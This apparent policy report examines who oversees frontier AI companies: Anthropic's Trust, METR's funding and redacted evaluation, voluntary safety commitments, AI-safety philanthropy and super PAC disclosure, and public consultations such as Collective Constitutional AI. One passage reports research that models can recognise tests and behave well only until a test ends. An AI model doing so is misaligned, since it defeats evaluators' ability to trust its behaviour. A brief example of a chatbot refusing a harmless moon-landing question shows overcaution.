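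The attorneys general had powers that no trustee has. They could compel disclosure of documents, sue, and ask a court to remove a charity's directors. They did not depend on OpenAI, so its employees' threats to leave for Microsoft would have given them no reason to back down. Voters elect both attorneys general and can vote them out.

The attorneys general also had limited authority. They negotiated in private, and their job was to protect charitable assets, which is much narrower than protecting the world from dangerous AI. They had this authority because OpenAI happened to start as a charity. Anthropic was never a charity, so no attorney general has the same authority over it.

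### Who pays METR?

Trustees, directors and the public need someone to tell them what a company's AI models can do. METR is one of the best-known groups that try to assess this. AI companies let it use their models free of charge, but it does not accept payment from them for its assessments, so a company cannot punish a bad review by cancelling a contract. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported that METR had announced $71 million in new donations over six months. Protos annualized this to $142 million, which is probably too high because donors often spread a commitment over several years.

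METR's policy leaves it dependent on donors. In September 2026 Kevin Bass, a Substack writer, alleged that this gave it a conflict of interest. He argued that Dustin Moskovitz's shares in Anthropic help fund Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, that both support METR, and that METR then gives Anthropic favourable reviews. He also alleged that the same money pays for journalism that raises the value of the shares by spreading fear of AI. His post drew nearly 5 million views, and he called on Congress to investigate. Protos said it had not evaluated whether his claims were true.

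Some of the links are well documented. Moskovitz said that all of his and Tuna's Anthropic shares are in their foundation. Coefficient has given $3.7 million to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. Tarbell says that Coefficient supplied most of its funding as of 2025, but that donors do not control its reporting.

The link between Moskovitz and METR is less certain. Protos names no grant from Coefficient to METR, and Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, replied that the Anthropic shares had not gone to Coefficient. His reply doesn't rule out an indirect link, because a couple who hold shares in one charitable vehicle can afford to give more from another. But Bass's theory also depends on METR having softened its findings to please a donor, and Protos reports no evidence that it did.

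Forbes estimated that the couple held at most 0.8% of Anthropic, which would be worth up to $14 billion at the company's valuation after its first day of trading. A 10% fall in the share price would then cost their charities up to $1.4 billion, more than Coefficient expects to spend on AI safety in 2026. How worrying this is depends on how much of METR's budget comes from them.

### Evidence the public cannot see

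In September 2026 Anthropic agreed to give METR access to its employees and internal transcripts for eight weeks. In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research.

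Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Readers can see the estimate but can't check whether the true figure is closer to 1.5 times or three times. Testing public models would not settle the question, since a company's best systems may be unreleased. METR's own view was also limited, because an evaluator can analyse only what the company lets it see.

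Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. If faster AI progress is dangerous, instructions for achieving it are dangerous too. But the information is also very valuable to competitors, so the company had a commercial reason to hide it. No outside body decided which parts needed to be secret, whereas a government advisory board made that judgement in the dispute over bird flu research.

METR also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, which is hard to reconcile with Bass's picture of a tame evaluator. Sceptics can answer that METR wrote this after his post had given it a strong reason to show its independence.

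An evaluator's findings also do not oblige a company to do anything. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress that applies whether the company observes the acceleration or only expects it. Five days after METR published an estimate of the acceleration already happening, Anthropic said in its amended share-sale filing that it had met the threshold, but only because of what it expected from future models. Anthropic was free to decide how much weight to give METR's estimate.

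### Promises that companies write for themselves

Thresholds of this kind belong to a wider system of voluntary commitments. Seven leading AI companies made promises to the White House in July 2023, more followed at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and several companies have published safety policies of their own. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, tested these commitments and five other arrangements against six requirements drawn from political theory. The requirements cover whether:

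- the people a decision binds could accept the reasons for it (legitimacy)
- someone can demand an explanation and impose a penalty (accountability)
- outsiders can correct or stop the AI system (corrigibility)
- affected people can challenge decisions (non-domination)
- decisions happen at the most local level that works (subsidiarity)
- the arrangement can survive the failure of one of its parts (resilience)

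Rost rated each arrangement as strong, adequate, strained or failing on each requirement. Companies' voluntary commitments failed on legitimacy, accountability, non-domination and resilience, and were strained on the other two. They received four of the five failing ratings out of 36 overall. The fifth went to Britain's AI Security Institute, which cannot make a company change or withhold a model. The US regulator of medical devices received no failing ratings and two strong ones.

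Rost credits the companies with spending more on safety than any law required, but objects that they define safety, test themselves against that definition and interpret the results. He writes that no external body could object or impose consequences when Anthropic revised its safety policy in May 2025 in ways that some observers thought weakened it. That is slightly too strong, because Anthropic's policy requires its board to consult the Trust about changes. But this consultation would not have met his standard for external oversight, because the trustees answer to no outside body.

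He acknowledges that he designed the framework and gave every rating himself, and that another analyst might disagree about borderline cases. The study also can't show whether voluntary commitments fail because they are voluntary or because the AI systems they cover are so hard to understand. The first explanation accounts for most of the low scores, since a promise to obey an outside inspector would score better regardless of the technology.

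The second explanation matters more for METR. Rost cites research in which advanced models could tell when they were being tested with up to 80% accuracy. A model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. Evaluators can prove that a model is able to do something dangerous, but not that it is unable to. Neither full access to a company's records nor an official appointment would remove that problem.

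California has already made some of these promises enforceable. Under SB 53, the state's attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its published safety framework. For a company worth more than a trillion dollars, the publicity would probably hurt more than the fine. Companies still write their own frameworks and can weaken them later if they publish the changes and their reasons.

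### Is private oversight better than none?

The strongest argument for private trustees and evaluators is that they already exist. METR's staff know how to test advanced models, and Anthropic gave them access within weeks, whereas most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take far longer to start. Britain's institute has found that official status does not guarantee access. Without METR, the public would know only what Anthropic chose to say about its own speed.

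The table applies the five tests to each body.

| | Anthropic's Trust | OpenAI Foundation | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorised it? | Anthropic's board | OpenAI's founders, with later conditions from two elected officials | Its founders, and each company that lets it in |
| Who can remove it? | Large majorities of shareholders can change its powers | A court could remove its directors if an attorney general sued | Donors can stop paying and companies can end its access |
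| Are its reasons public? | A short commentary each year | Partly | Yes, apart from what companies redact |
| Can affected people contest its decisions? | No | Only by persuading an attorney general | Only through public criticism |
| Can its mistakes be undone? | It can replace a bad director, but not reverse a harmful release | The same | It can correct a report, perhaps too late |

METR's poor answers matter less than the Trust's because METR only publishes findings, while the Trust helps decide who runs one of the most powerful companies in the world. The Trust therefore needs better authorisation than METR, but its authorisation comes from the company it oversees.

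Companies can fairly say that nobody else was doing this work when they set these bodies up. As with donors, that argument holds only while governments do not do the work, and a company that lobbies against a regulator has less right to use it. The argument also justifies private oversight only as a temporary measure. A company that says its private overseers make public ones unnecessary has to show that they would prevail in a serious disagreement with management. The only such disagreement so far ended with most of the overseers losing their seats.

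Private expertise and public authority can also work together. Listed companies pay private accountants to audit their books, which sounds like a worse conflict of interest than METR's. But American law requires the audit, makes it a crime to mislead the auditor, and has a public board inspect the auditors' work. Congress created that board in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed and it emerged that its auditor had approved misleading accounts. The private verifiers in the FRONTIER and MONITOR bills would resemble these auditors. METR could do much the same work as now, but Anthropic could no longer decide whether to let it in.

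## What would disclosure and different ways of making grants change?

Congress may take years to create official auditors for AI companies, but donors don't need a law to publish more about their grants or to let other people choose some of them.

### What funders publish now

An American private foundation must list every grant, with its amount and recipient, in a tax return that anyone can read. It does not have to explain its choices or say which applicants it turned down.

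In *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, Coefficient Giving promises a database entry for the "vast majority" of its grants, usually within a few months. It makes rare exceptions when publicity could endanger grantees or make their work much less effective, especially in sensitive political settings. People who worry about Coefficient's political influence would most like to see the grants it leaves out.

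Coefficient once tried to explain every grant in detail. *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* (Karnofsky, 2016) explains why it stopped. Two blog posts on the case for funding AI safety had taken Karnofsky more than 70 hours and still gave only an outline. He also argued that publishing a grantee's plans could help its opponents, and that the most useful criticism came from specialists anyway. The last reason is weak in a small field, because many of the specialists want Coefficient's money. Coefficient kept publishing short summaries of most grants until mid-2025. It now expects to give $1 billion a year to AI safety, and it explains individual grants less than it did when it gave a small fraction of that.

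For each grant in 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund published how much each group of evaluators had recommended. Anyone can see that it recommended $548,000 for METR and ask whether it matters that the donor, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic. But the fund keeps applications and its evaluations of them private unless the applicant agrees, so outsiders can't tell what it rejected. Manifund posts proposals online before they are funded, so readers can also see the ones that don't get funding.

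A funder can publish information about its rejections without embarrassing anyone. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), the announcement from Scott Alexander's small grant programme, reported 42 grants from 654 applications and said that conflicts of interest ruled out some good ideas. A larger funder could also report how many applications it received and funded on each subject.

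The Paul Hamlyn Foundation shares data on its grants as a spreadsheet (*Transparency*), with support from 360Giving, a British project that helps funders publish data openly. If AI safety funders all used one format, researchers could more easily spot money that is counted twice because it passes through two funders.

### Public First Action's hidden donors

Political money is harder to trace than research grants. Public First Action, the non-profit that campaigns for AI safeguards, calls accountability and transparency its top AI policy issue. But in April 2026, Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* calculated that the group's three super PACs had received at least $5.5 million from donors whose names the group kept secret.

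Citation Needed's *Public First*, a page that tracks the network's money, lists seven transfers from Public First Action between December 2025 and February 2026, totaling $5.55 million. Anthropic, the only publicly known donor, had barred the group from using its $20 million to influence federal elections, so the money for these transfers must have come from someone else.

The hidden amount has grown since then. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found that Public First Action had given the three super PACs $24.3 million by November. Anthropic (2026) had put the same restriction on its second $20 million, so all of that money should have come from other donors. But the restriction achieves less than it seems to, because if Anthropic pays for public education, other donors' money is free for elections.

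Public First Action also gave $2 million to the Latino Victory Fund, which spent the same amount supporting Manny Rutinel in a Colorado primary on 30 June. The advertisements covered subjects such as immigration and drug prices. According to Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC*, the fund did not have to report the gift until July. The arrangement was legal, but Coloradans voted without knowing that an AI group was involved.

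The industry's side has secret donors too.

| Group | What it supports | Does it name its donors? |
|---|---|---|
| Public First Action | AI safeguards | No, though Anthropic announced its own gifts |
| Its three super PACs | AI safeguards | Yes, but much of the money comes from Public First Action |
| Leading the Future | Lighter regulation | Yes |
| Build American AI | Lighter regulation | No |
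| Innovation Council Action | Trump's AI policy | No |
| US Chamber of Commerce | Business interests | No, though Meta and Microsoft are members |

Leading the Future is more open than Public First Action about who pays for its election work. Koltai traces $125 million to the Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders. Where the money goes is less clear. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) describes a complaint about two super PACs in the network. They allegedly sent over 90% of their spending, more than $10 million, to two companies that had registered on the same day and gave mail centres as their addresses.

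Some groups' totals are also impossible to check. Innovation Council Action said it would spend $100 million, but almost three months later Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* found no sign of any spending. Public First Action told Axios that it had raised $80 million (*AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026), and nobody outside the group can confirm that figure either.

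Voters can't learn what a donor wants from a name alone. Leading the Future's network praised a Utah Democrat for fighting Trump's movement and a Texas Republican for being a "MAGA warrior". Public First Action's super PACs also tailored their message to each party's voters. None of the advertisements Koltai uses for this comparison mentions AI.

### When donors have reason to hide

Anonymity can protect people who challenge the powerful. In the 1950s Alabama demanded the membership lists of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), a civil rights group. People known to be members had lost jobs and faced violence. The Supreme Court ruled in 1958 that the group could keep the lists private.

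Employees of an AI company may have a milder version of this fear. The filings behind Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) show a $5,000 gift to the Public First super PAC from someone at OpenAI, whose president funds the opposing side. Anyone at OpenAI can look up the donor's name. After the White House memo of September 2026, other donors might reasonably fear that the administration would retaliate.

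The argument for donor privacy is strongest for small donors, who have little power over anyone. A person who gives $2 million is trying to change who governs, and voters have a better claim to know that donor's identity. The DISCLOSE Act, which has failed repeatedly in the Senate, would make groups that spend on elections name donors of $10,000 or more. A useful version would also require the groups to name them before people vote. In *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), Campaign Legal Center supports stronger disclosure but thinks the real solution is to end unlimited election spending.

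### Does disclosure change anything?

Experiments suggest that disclosure can make political advertisements less persuasive. The political scientists Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky found that an attack ad from an unfamiliar group did less damage when people learned who had paid for it.

Readers don't always use funding disclosures well. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) showed 269 American doctors summaries of imaginary drug trials. The doctors were about half as willing to prescribe a drug when a company was listed as the trial's funder as when the National Institutes of Health was. They discounted rigorous company-funded trials as heavily as weak ones. Someone who learns that Coefficient funded a study of AI may likewise dismiss it even if the evidence is good.

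Disclosure can even make advice worse. In an experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005), advisers examined a jar of coins and helped other people guess its value. Some advisers earned more if the guesses were too high. When these advisers had to disclose this, their average suggestion rose from about $20 to about $24, perhaps because they felt the warning excused them. The guessers discounted the advice, but not by enough, and did worse than people who had received no warning.

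In later experiments, Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted an adviser less after hearing about a conflict of interest but felt more pressure to follow the advice, because refusing would look like an accusation. They felt less pressure when a third party disclosed the conflict. A senator might therefore find it easier to question a fellow's advice after reading about the funding in a public register than after hearing about it from the fellow.

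Most people never look at such registers. The United States publishes drug companies' payments to doctors, but a survey after the database opened found that only 5% of patients knew whether their own doctor had received any. Journalists and opponents do look, as Transformer's calculations show, so voluntary disclosure puts open organisations at a disadvantage. Encode named its funders and The Stanford Review used the list against it, while the donors behind Public First Action's super PACs escaped that scrutiny. A rule that covered everyone would remove that disadvantage.

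### Letting other people choose

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has gone further than most AI safety donors in sharing decisions with several evaluators. Tallinn, the main funder, chooses the evaluators. Before they consider an application, the applicant normally needs a small early grant from someone Tallinn or an adviser trusts. Over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one. Software then combines the evaluators' estimates by simulating them spending the money. In a 2021 round, the simulated evaluators took turns giving $1,000 at a time to whichever applicant they valued most. But funders "always have final say," according to *SFF's "S-process" for making grant recommendations*.

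Because evaluators take turns instead of voting, one enthusiast can fund a project that everybody else thinks is worthless. In 2025 the fund recommended $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety groups, and nearly all of it came from the three evaluators on a track about freedom. A Cornell laboratory that studies responsible AI received $170,000, all from the Fairness Track. The software simulated an evaluator who held everyone's average opinion, and that evaluator gave neither group anything. Other evaluators may already have met the groups' needs, so this doesn't prove that a consensus would have rejected them.

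Tallinn's choice of evaluators still limits how varied the results can be. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2021 round, most of the $9.6 million went to groups with effective altruist branding, although the fund has no formal link to the movement. For 2026 it added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement, with their own evaluators. This widens the range of subjects, but Tallinn also approved that list.

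**Regranting** gives chosen individuals a budget to spend as they think best. Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund gave away roughly $30 million this way by mid-2022. Its regrantors reached people whom the fund's small staff would not have found, but the fund collapsed before anyone could judge most of the results. Manifund runs a smaller, public programme. Regranting spreads decisions among more people, but if a donor picks only friends, the grants will mostly reflect the opinions of that circle.

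**Lotteries** reduce the advantage of knowing the right people. If 100 proposals pass a quality check and there is money for 20, each has a one in five chance, even if the applicant has criticized the funder. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery for some unusual medical research since 2013. In a survey of applicants, 63% accepted the lottery for those grants, but only 40% wanted it for other grants. Winners liked it more than losers did. Nobody has shown that lotteries produce better research, and somebody must still run the quality check.

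**Panels of affected people** already control large sums. The Global Fund, which pays for work on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, has 20 voting board seats. Donors hold ten, and the other ten belong to recipient countries, charities and people living with the diseases. A decision normally needs two-thirds of each group, so the donors can't outvote the other group. The fund has spent tens of billions of dollars under this system, which shows that it can work on a large scale. The system is harder to copy for extinction risk, because everyone is affected and no patients' group can choose a representative.

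**Pooled funds** can survive the loss of one donor if no donor dominates. In AI safety, a strict limit on each donor's share would keep much of the money out of the fund. Known grant-makers other than Coefficient gave about $157 million in 2025. If they had all joined one fund and no member could supply more than a quarter of it, Coefficient could have added at most $52 million of its $409 million. The rest would have been given outside the fund or not reached researchers at all.

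**Matching** rewards applicants for finding other supporters. METR had to raise money elsewhere to receive $428,000 of its $548,000. That protects its independence only if the new donors are really different, and many potential donors work at AI companies. Governments can also match donations with public money. New York City adds $8 for every dollar of a resident's small political donation, so a $250 gift to a candidate for mayor is worth $2,250. A government could support AI research in the same way, but if it simply matched billionaires' gifts, it would be spending taxes on their priorities.

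### Would consensus have stopped the field from starting?

In 2005 few panels of ordinary citizens or established scientists would have paid anyone to study the danger of superhuman AI. Defenders of donors' freedom say that this is the drawback of collective decisions. Coefficient has long practised "hits-based giving", which accepts many failures in return for an occasional huge success. Davis (2018), writing for its website, argued that this approach greatly limits the value of holding individual grantees to account.

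Suppose ten people score two projects. All ten give the first 6 out of 10. One gives the second 10 and the other nine give it 2, for an average of 2.8. A panel that goes by the average will choose the first. But if projects like the second have a 5% chance of enormous success, a donor who backs 20 of them can expect about one to succeed. There is also about a one in three chance that none will, an outcome a committee would find hard to explain.

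This is a good objection to committees that require agreement, but not to regranting, lotteries or taking turns, none of which need a consensus. It also assumes that the donor favors ideas other funders don't already support. That was true of AI safety in 2005, but Coefficient is now the field's establishment, and an unpopular idea may be one that Coefficient dislikes.

A split budget would answer most of the objection. Coefficient could keep control of 90% of its AI safety money and let outsiders distribute the other 10%. Under its plans for 2026, the outsiders' share would be $100 million, nearly three times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave in 2025. After a few years, independent reviewers could compare the two sets of grants without knowing who had chosen which. The risk is that Coefficient would use the outsiders' share as a token to deflect complaints about the rest.

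It would also make sense to divide the money by type of grant, and to give outsiders more say over grants for lobbying and training officials than over grants for early research. Hits-based giving, which accepts many failures for the chance of a few large successes, is a weak justification for experiments that affect a legislature.

Outsiders would also need different organisations to fund. Leicht describes a draft federal bill from 2026 that combined strong safety rules with limits on state laws. The leading AI safety groups rejected it, and one ran advertisements against Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors. Leicht therefore wants new donors to build a range of organisations with competing strategies instead of giving more to the existing ones.

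### Conflicts of interest and critics

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires staff who investigate grants to list their relevant relationships at least once a year, including romantic partners, close friends and former employers. Its legal team can tell the people approving a grant, bring in an independent reviewer, or take the investigator off the grant. The rules are sensible, but Coefficient enforces them itself, and the public summary covers staff without mentioning the couple whose money they give away.

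The public also needs to see individual conflicts of interest. When Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, its write-up disclosed Karnofsky's household and family ties to OpenAI staff, including Dario Amodei. Readers would not have learned this from a database entry that gave only the date, amount and recipient.

Recusal, or stepping out of a decision because of a conflict of interest, works best when many others can decide. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, evaluators have voted on one another's declared conflicts, and an evaluator with a conflict can answer questions about a group but not fund it. In 2025 two leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute were evaluators on the main track, which supplied only $46,000 of the institute's $1.6 million. But the evaluators who supplied the rest worked in the same small field, and a recusal rule can't do much about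 shared loyalties.

Rules about conflicts also don't protect people who criticise a funder. After *Democratising Risk* appeared, Carla Zoe Cremer wrote that senior scholars had privately told her and Kemp that they could lose grants for criticising effective altruism's leading figures. This is evidence that people feared losing grants, not that anyone withdrew one. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund's decision to drop a researcher over public statements will not have reassured people with that fear.

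Before FTX collapsed, Cremer took a list of reforms to William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism. She wanted protection for whistleblowers, more openness about how money moved, and trials that used small sums to test rotating panels and lotteries. She hoped effective altruists would make funding decisions collectively within five years.

The movement adopted the easier reforms. In 2022 it awarded $120,000 in prizes for criticism. The prizes rewarded critics the judges liked but did not protect anyone's job. After the collapse, some of its members studied boards, conflicts of interest and whistleblowing, but left each organisation to decide what to change. A charity that housed several of the main organisations began to separate them. Users of the movement's web forum have voted on how to give away sums of tens of thousands of dollars. No major funder has adopted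 collective decision-making, and a typical Coefficient grant now needs fewer approvals.

A funder could protect critics more directly by promising in its contracts not to end a grant because of lawful criticism, and by letting an outside arbitrator settle disputes. That would not help a researcher whose grant expired, since the funder could say it had found a better project. Anonymous surveys of grantees, which some large American foundations commission and publish, could at least show whether people are afraid to speak.

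### What an open donor still decides

If Coefficient published the reasons for its grants, enforced strict conflict-of-interest rules and let a mixed panel choose half the grants, people could understand its decisions and change some of them. But Tuna and Moskovitz would still decide how much to give, what the panel was for and whether it met again the next year.

The donors could give up their control of the money by handing it permanently to a board they could not dismiss. The public would no longer depend on one couple's wishes, but would still have no vote. The donors would choose the first board, and its members would probably choose their successors, as Anthropic's trustees do. For example, the foundation of the publisher Paul Hamlyn, who died in 2001, is open about its grants, but nobody outside it can overrule its trustees.

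## Can citizens' assemblies and public consultations supply a mandate?

Instead of choosing a panel themselves, donors, companies and governments could let a lottery choose it. In a citizens' assembly, people picked by lottery to resemble the population hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. There have been over 1,000 such assemblies worldwide, according to DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?*

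If an assembly recommended limits on AI, supporters of the limits could say the public had asked for them. How true that was would depend on who took part, who wrote the question and whether anyone with authority had promised to act on the answer.

### How an assembly works

Belgium's panel on AI met over three weekends in early 2024. The organisers sent 16,000 invitations and ended up with 60 members, according to Agence Europe (2024). In most assemblies, the organisers hold a second draw among those who accept, and adjust it so that the group matches the population on characteristics such as age, sex, region and education. Members then question experts and meet in small groups, where a facilitator stops the most confident people from doing all the talking. At the end they vote on recommendations or agree on a text.

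The second draw corrects only for the traits the organisers measure. People who will give up three weekends to discuss AI are probably more interested in politics than their neighbours, and they may trust experts more.

A small panel can also miss small groups altogether. If 1% of the population has a particular illness, the chance that a randomly chosen panel of 100 includes nobody with it is about 37% (0.99^100). For a panel of 60 the chance is about 55%, and it takes roughly 300 members to bring it down to 5%. These patients might lose more than anyone if a country slowed down medical AI. Organisers can reserve a seat for them, but only if they think of it beforehand.

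Close votes deserve little weight for a similar reason. If a country is evenly divided, more than a third of random panels of 100 people will split 55 to 45 or wider.

### How the public wrote rules for a chatbot

The best-documented attempt to put public opinion into an AI model is a 2023 experiment by Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that a survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but excluded people with no familiarity with generative AI.

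The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements. Participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything irrelevant, which left 275 statements.

Software then sorted the voters into two groups with different voting patterns. To score a statement, the researchers multiplied the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed, the score was 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723. A statement supported by 95% of the larger group but only 40% of the smaller one would score 0.38, even though about three-quarters of all participants agreed with it.

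The researchers chose this score to stop a majority from overriding a minority, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is not quite right to call the process a kind of majority rule. But the score protects only minorities large enough for the software to find.

The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 different ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own list of principles, or "constitution". They merged overlapping statements and reworded each as an instruction. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". During training, an AI model compared pairs of answers and picked the one that better fitted a principle, and the chatbot learned from those choices. The researchers trained a second chatbot the same way on Anthropic's constitution, so any difference between the two should come from the principles.

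About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public put more emphasis on impartiality and on making answers easy to understand and suitable for people with disabilities. On a standard test, the public's chatbot showed less bias in all nine categories, and it did equally well at language and maths. Human raters found the two chatbots about equally helpful but slightly preferred Anthropic's on harmlessness. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public's chatbot explained why it was real, while Anthropic's refused to answer.

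These results show that public input can change a model without making it less capable, but not that the model follows the public's wishes, which the researchers had no direct way to measure. The researchers also did not ask participants what to do when two principles conflict. They dropped the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because changing the constitution could not give the chatbot that ability.

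Participants could therefore affect how a chatbot talked but not what Anthropic built. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and warn against presenting their method as suitable for deciding how to run or govern a company.

Anthropic had not promised to adopt the results, though it later added a principle about disability rights to the constitution for its Claude models. In January 2026 it published a new constitution. Landemore writes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that a small internal team wrote it with help from the model and a few outside experts. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, objects that such a thorough document seems to settle questions the public should still be debating.

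### What OpenAI and Meta asked

OpenAI began by paying other people to design consultations. In *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), its non-profit offered ten grants of $100,000. Teams could choose from a list of questions, such as when a chatbot should give medical advice, or write their own. OpenAI said the results were not intended to be binding, "at least for now".

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that one team produced guidelines, including some on vaccine information, that more than 72% of Democrats, Republicans and independents supported. But it also reports that many teams saw opinions change from day to day, and that some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI. A company could therefore get a different "public view" by asking on another day or recruiting in another way.

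In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to prompts that OpenAI had selected. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time, and most of the disagreement concerned politics, sexual content and conspiracy theories. OpenAI changed some rules as a result and rejected other changes after an internal review.

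The 80% figure is weaker support for the rules than it appears, because participants never read them. They saw only sample answers, and OpenAI used its own model to determine what the rules implied. The company also didn't check with participants whether the changes matched what they had meant.

Meta's Community Forums involve more discussion. Participants read briefing materials, talk in groups of eight to ten on a platform with an AI moderator, question experts, and fill in a survey before and after. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab helps run the forums and publishes the results, but Meta decides how to use them. At the October 2023 forum, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should behave.

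Meta says in *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* that the forum helped persuade its designers to make AI agents more neutral by default. Participants also overwhelmingly agreed that chatbots should draw on people's past conversations, as long as users knew about it. That answer suits a company that wants to personalise its products. It may still be what people want, but outsiders can't tell which changes Meta would have made without the forum.

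A single forum in November 2025 served six companies, including Meta, Microsoft and PayPal. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that the 503 participants, from India and the United States, were wary of letting AI agents handle medical or financial tasks but more open to it if the user had to approve the final step. Weinberg (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argues that democratic institutions are not yet equipped to govern this kind of AI-assisted deliberation.

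The Collective Intelligence Project also runs Global Dialogues, a series of online consultations with people in many countries. Its *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* announced a round on AI agents. An independent organiser can ask questions that a company would avoid, but has no power to make the company act on the answers.

### Belgium's panel and the charge of decoration

Belgium's elected government organised its panel through the Foreign Ministry, which chose AI as the theme. The ministry asked the 60 members how AI should develop in Europe, what risks and opportunities it carried, and what European governments and companies should focus on over the next five years. The members produced nine "key messages" calling for AI that is responsible and serves everyone.

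Petit and Oleart (2026) attended all three weekends of the panel and criticise it in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*. The organisers told members that Europe was lagging behind the United States and China, and the experts mostly presented AI's benefits. Members could discuss how AI should develop, but not whether it should. The organisers asked for broad "visions" instead of specific recommendations. EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act, Europe's main AI law, more than two months before the panel first met.

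Petit and Oleart call this "citizenwashing", meaning that officials use a panel to make it look as if the public supports what they were going to do anyway. Their other example is a 2023 European Commission panel on virtual worlds, such as Meta's metaverse. The Commission asked the panel's 150 members how to develop "desirable and fair" virtual worlds, which left no room to ask whether Europe should develop them at all. Organisers showed a promotional video by the carmaker Renault, and had a comedy troupe answer members' questions alongside the experts. The panel mentioned binding legislation in only one of its 23 recommendations.

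Petit and Oleart show that the organisers closely controlled the discussion. It is harder to show that this changed the result, because some citizens do want more investment in technology and nobody ran a second panel with a different briefing. The Belgian members did not simply repeat official policy either. In the Belgian EU Presidency's *Citizens’ panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics*, the government itself reported that some distance remained between citizens' concerns and the AI Act.

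| Exercise | Sponsor or organiser | Who chose the question? | Who took part? | Main result | What followed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | The organisers, but participants added statements | 1,002 US adults | Rules stressing impartiality and accessibility | An experimental model, and one principle for Claude |
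| Democratic Inputs, 2023 | OpenAI's non-profit | OpenAI or the ten teams | Separate groups for each team | Prototype methods and guidelines | A new research team at OpenAI |
| Collective alignment, 2025 | OpenAI | OpenAI | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | About 80% agreement with OpenAI's rules | OpenAI adopted some changes |
| Community Forum, 2023 | Meta | Meta | 1,545 people in four countries | Support for openness and user control | Product changes that Meta chose |
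| Global Dialogues | The Collective Intelligence Project | The organiser | People in many countries, online | Views on AI agents, among other subjects | No company or government had to respond |
| Belgian panel, 2024 | Belgian government | The foreign ministry | 60 people, by lottery | Nine key messages | Officials received them as "inspiration" |

None of these exercises bound anyone or was mainly about catastrophic risk, and the same is true of two more from late 2025. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes 202 people across the United States and 52 in Colorado debating a Colorado law about algorithms that make decisions about people. In Switzerland, 40 citizens agreed on 20 proposals about AI in general, according to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). The nearest precedent for an assembly on catastrophic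 AI risk may still be the Cambridge review board of 1976, whose members were hand-picked by a city official.

### How Ireland turned recommendations into law

Ireland's assembly on abortion had a route to legislation from the start. Parliament created it in 2016, set its topics and required the government to respond to every recommendation. Ninety-nine citizens and a judge met over five weekends. They heard from doctors, lawyers, campaigners on both sides, and women who had faced the decision. In April 2017, 87% voted against keeping the constitution's near-total ban unchanged, and 64% voted to allow abortion without requiring a particular reason.

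A parliamentary committee then examined the report and recommended repealing the ban. In May 2018 voters agreed, by 66% to 34%, and parliament passed a new abortion law that December. The assembly helped politicians take on a subject they had avoided for years, but the authority to change the law came from the referendum and parliament.

A later Irish assembly shows why the referendum matters. In 2021 it recommended changing what the constitution says about women, care and the family. The government put two amendments to a referendum in March 2024, and voters rejected both, with 68% and 74% voting no. Many campaigners blamed the government for weakening the assembly's proposal on care, so the result may not have been a verdict on the assembly itself. But if the government had treated the assembly's vote as the public's consent, it would have changed the constitution against the wishes of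 most people who voted in the referendum.

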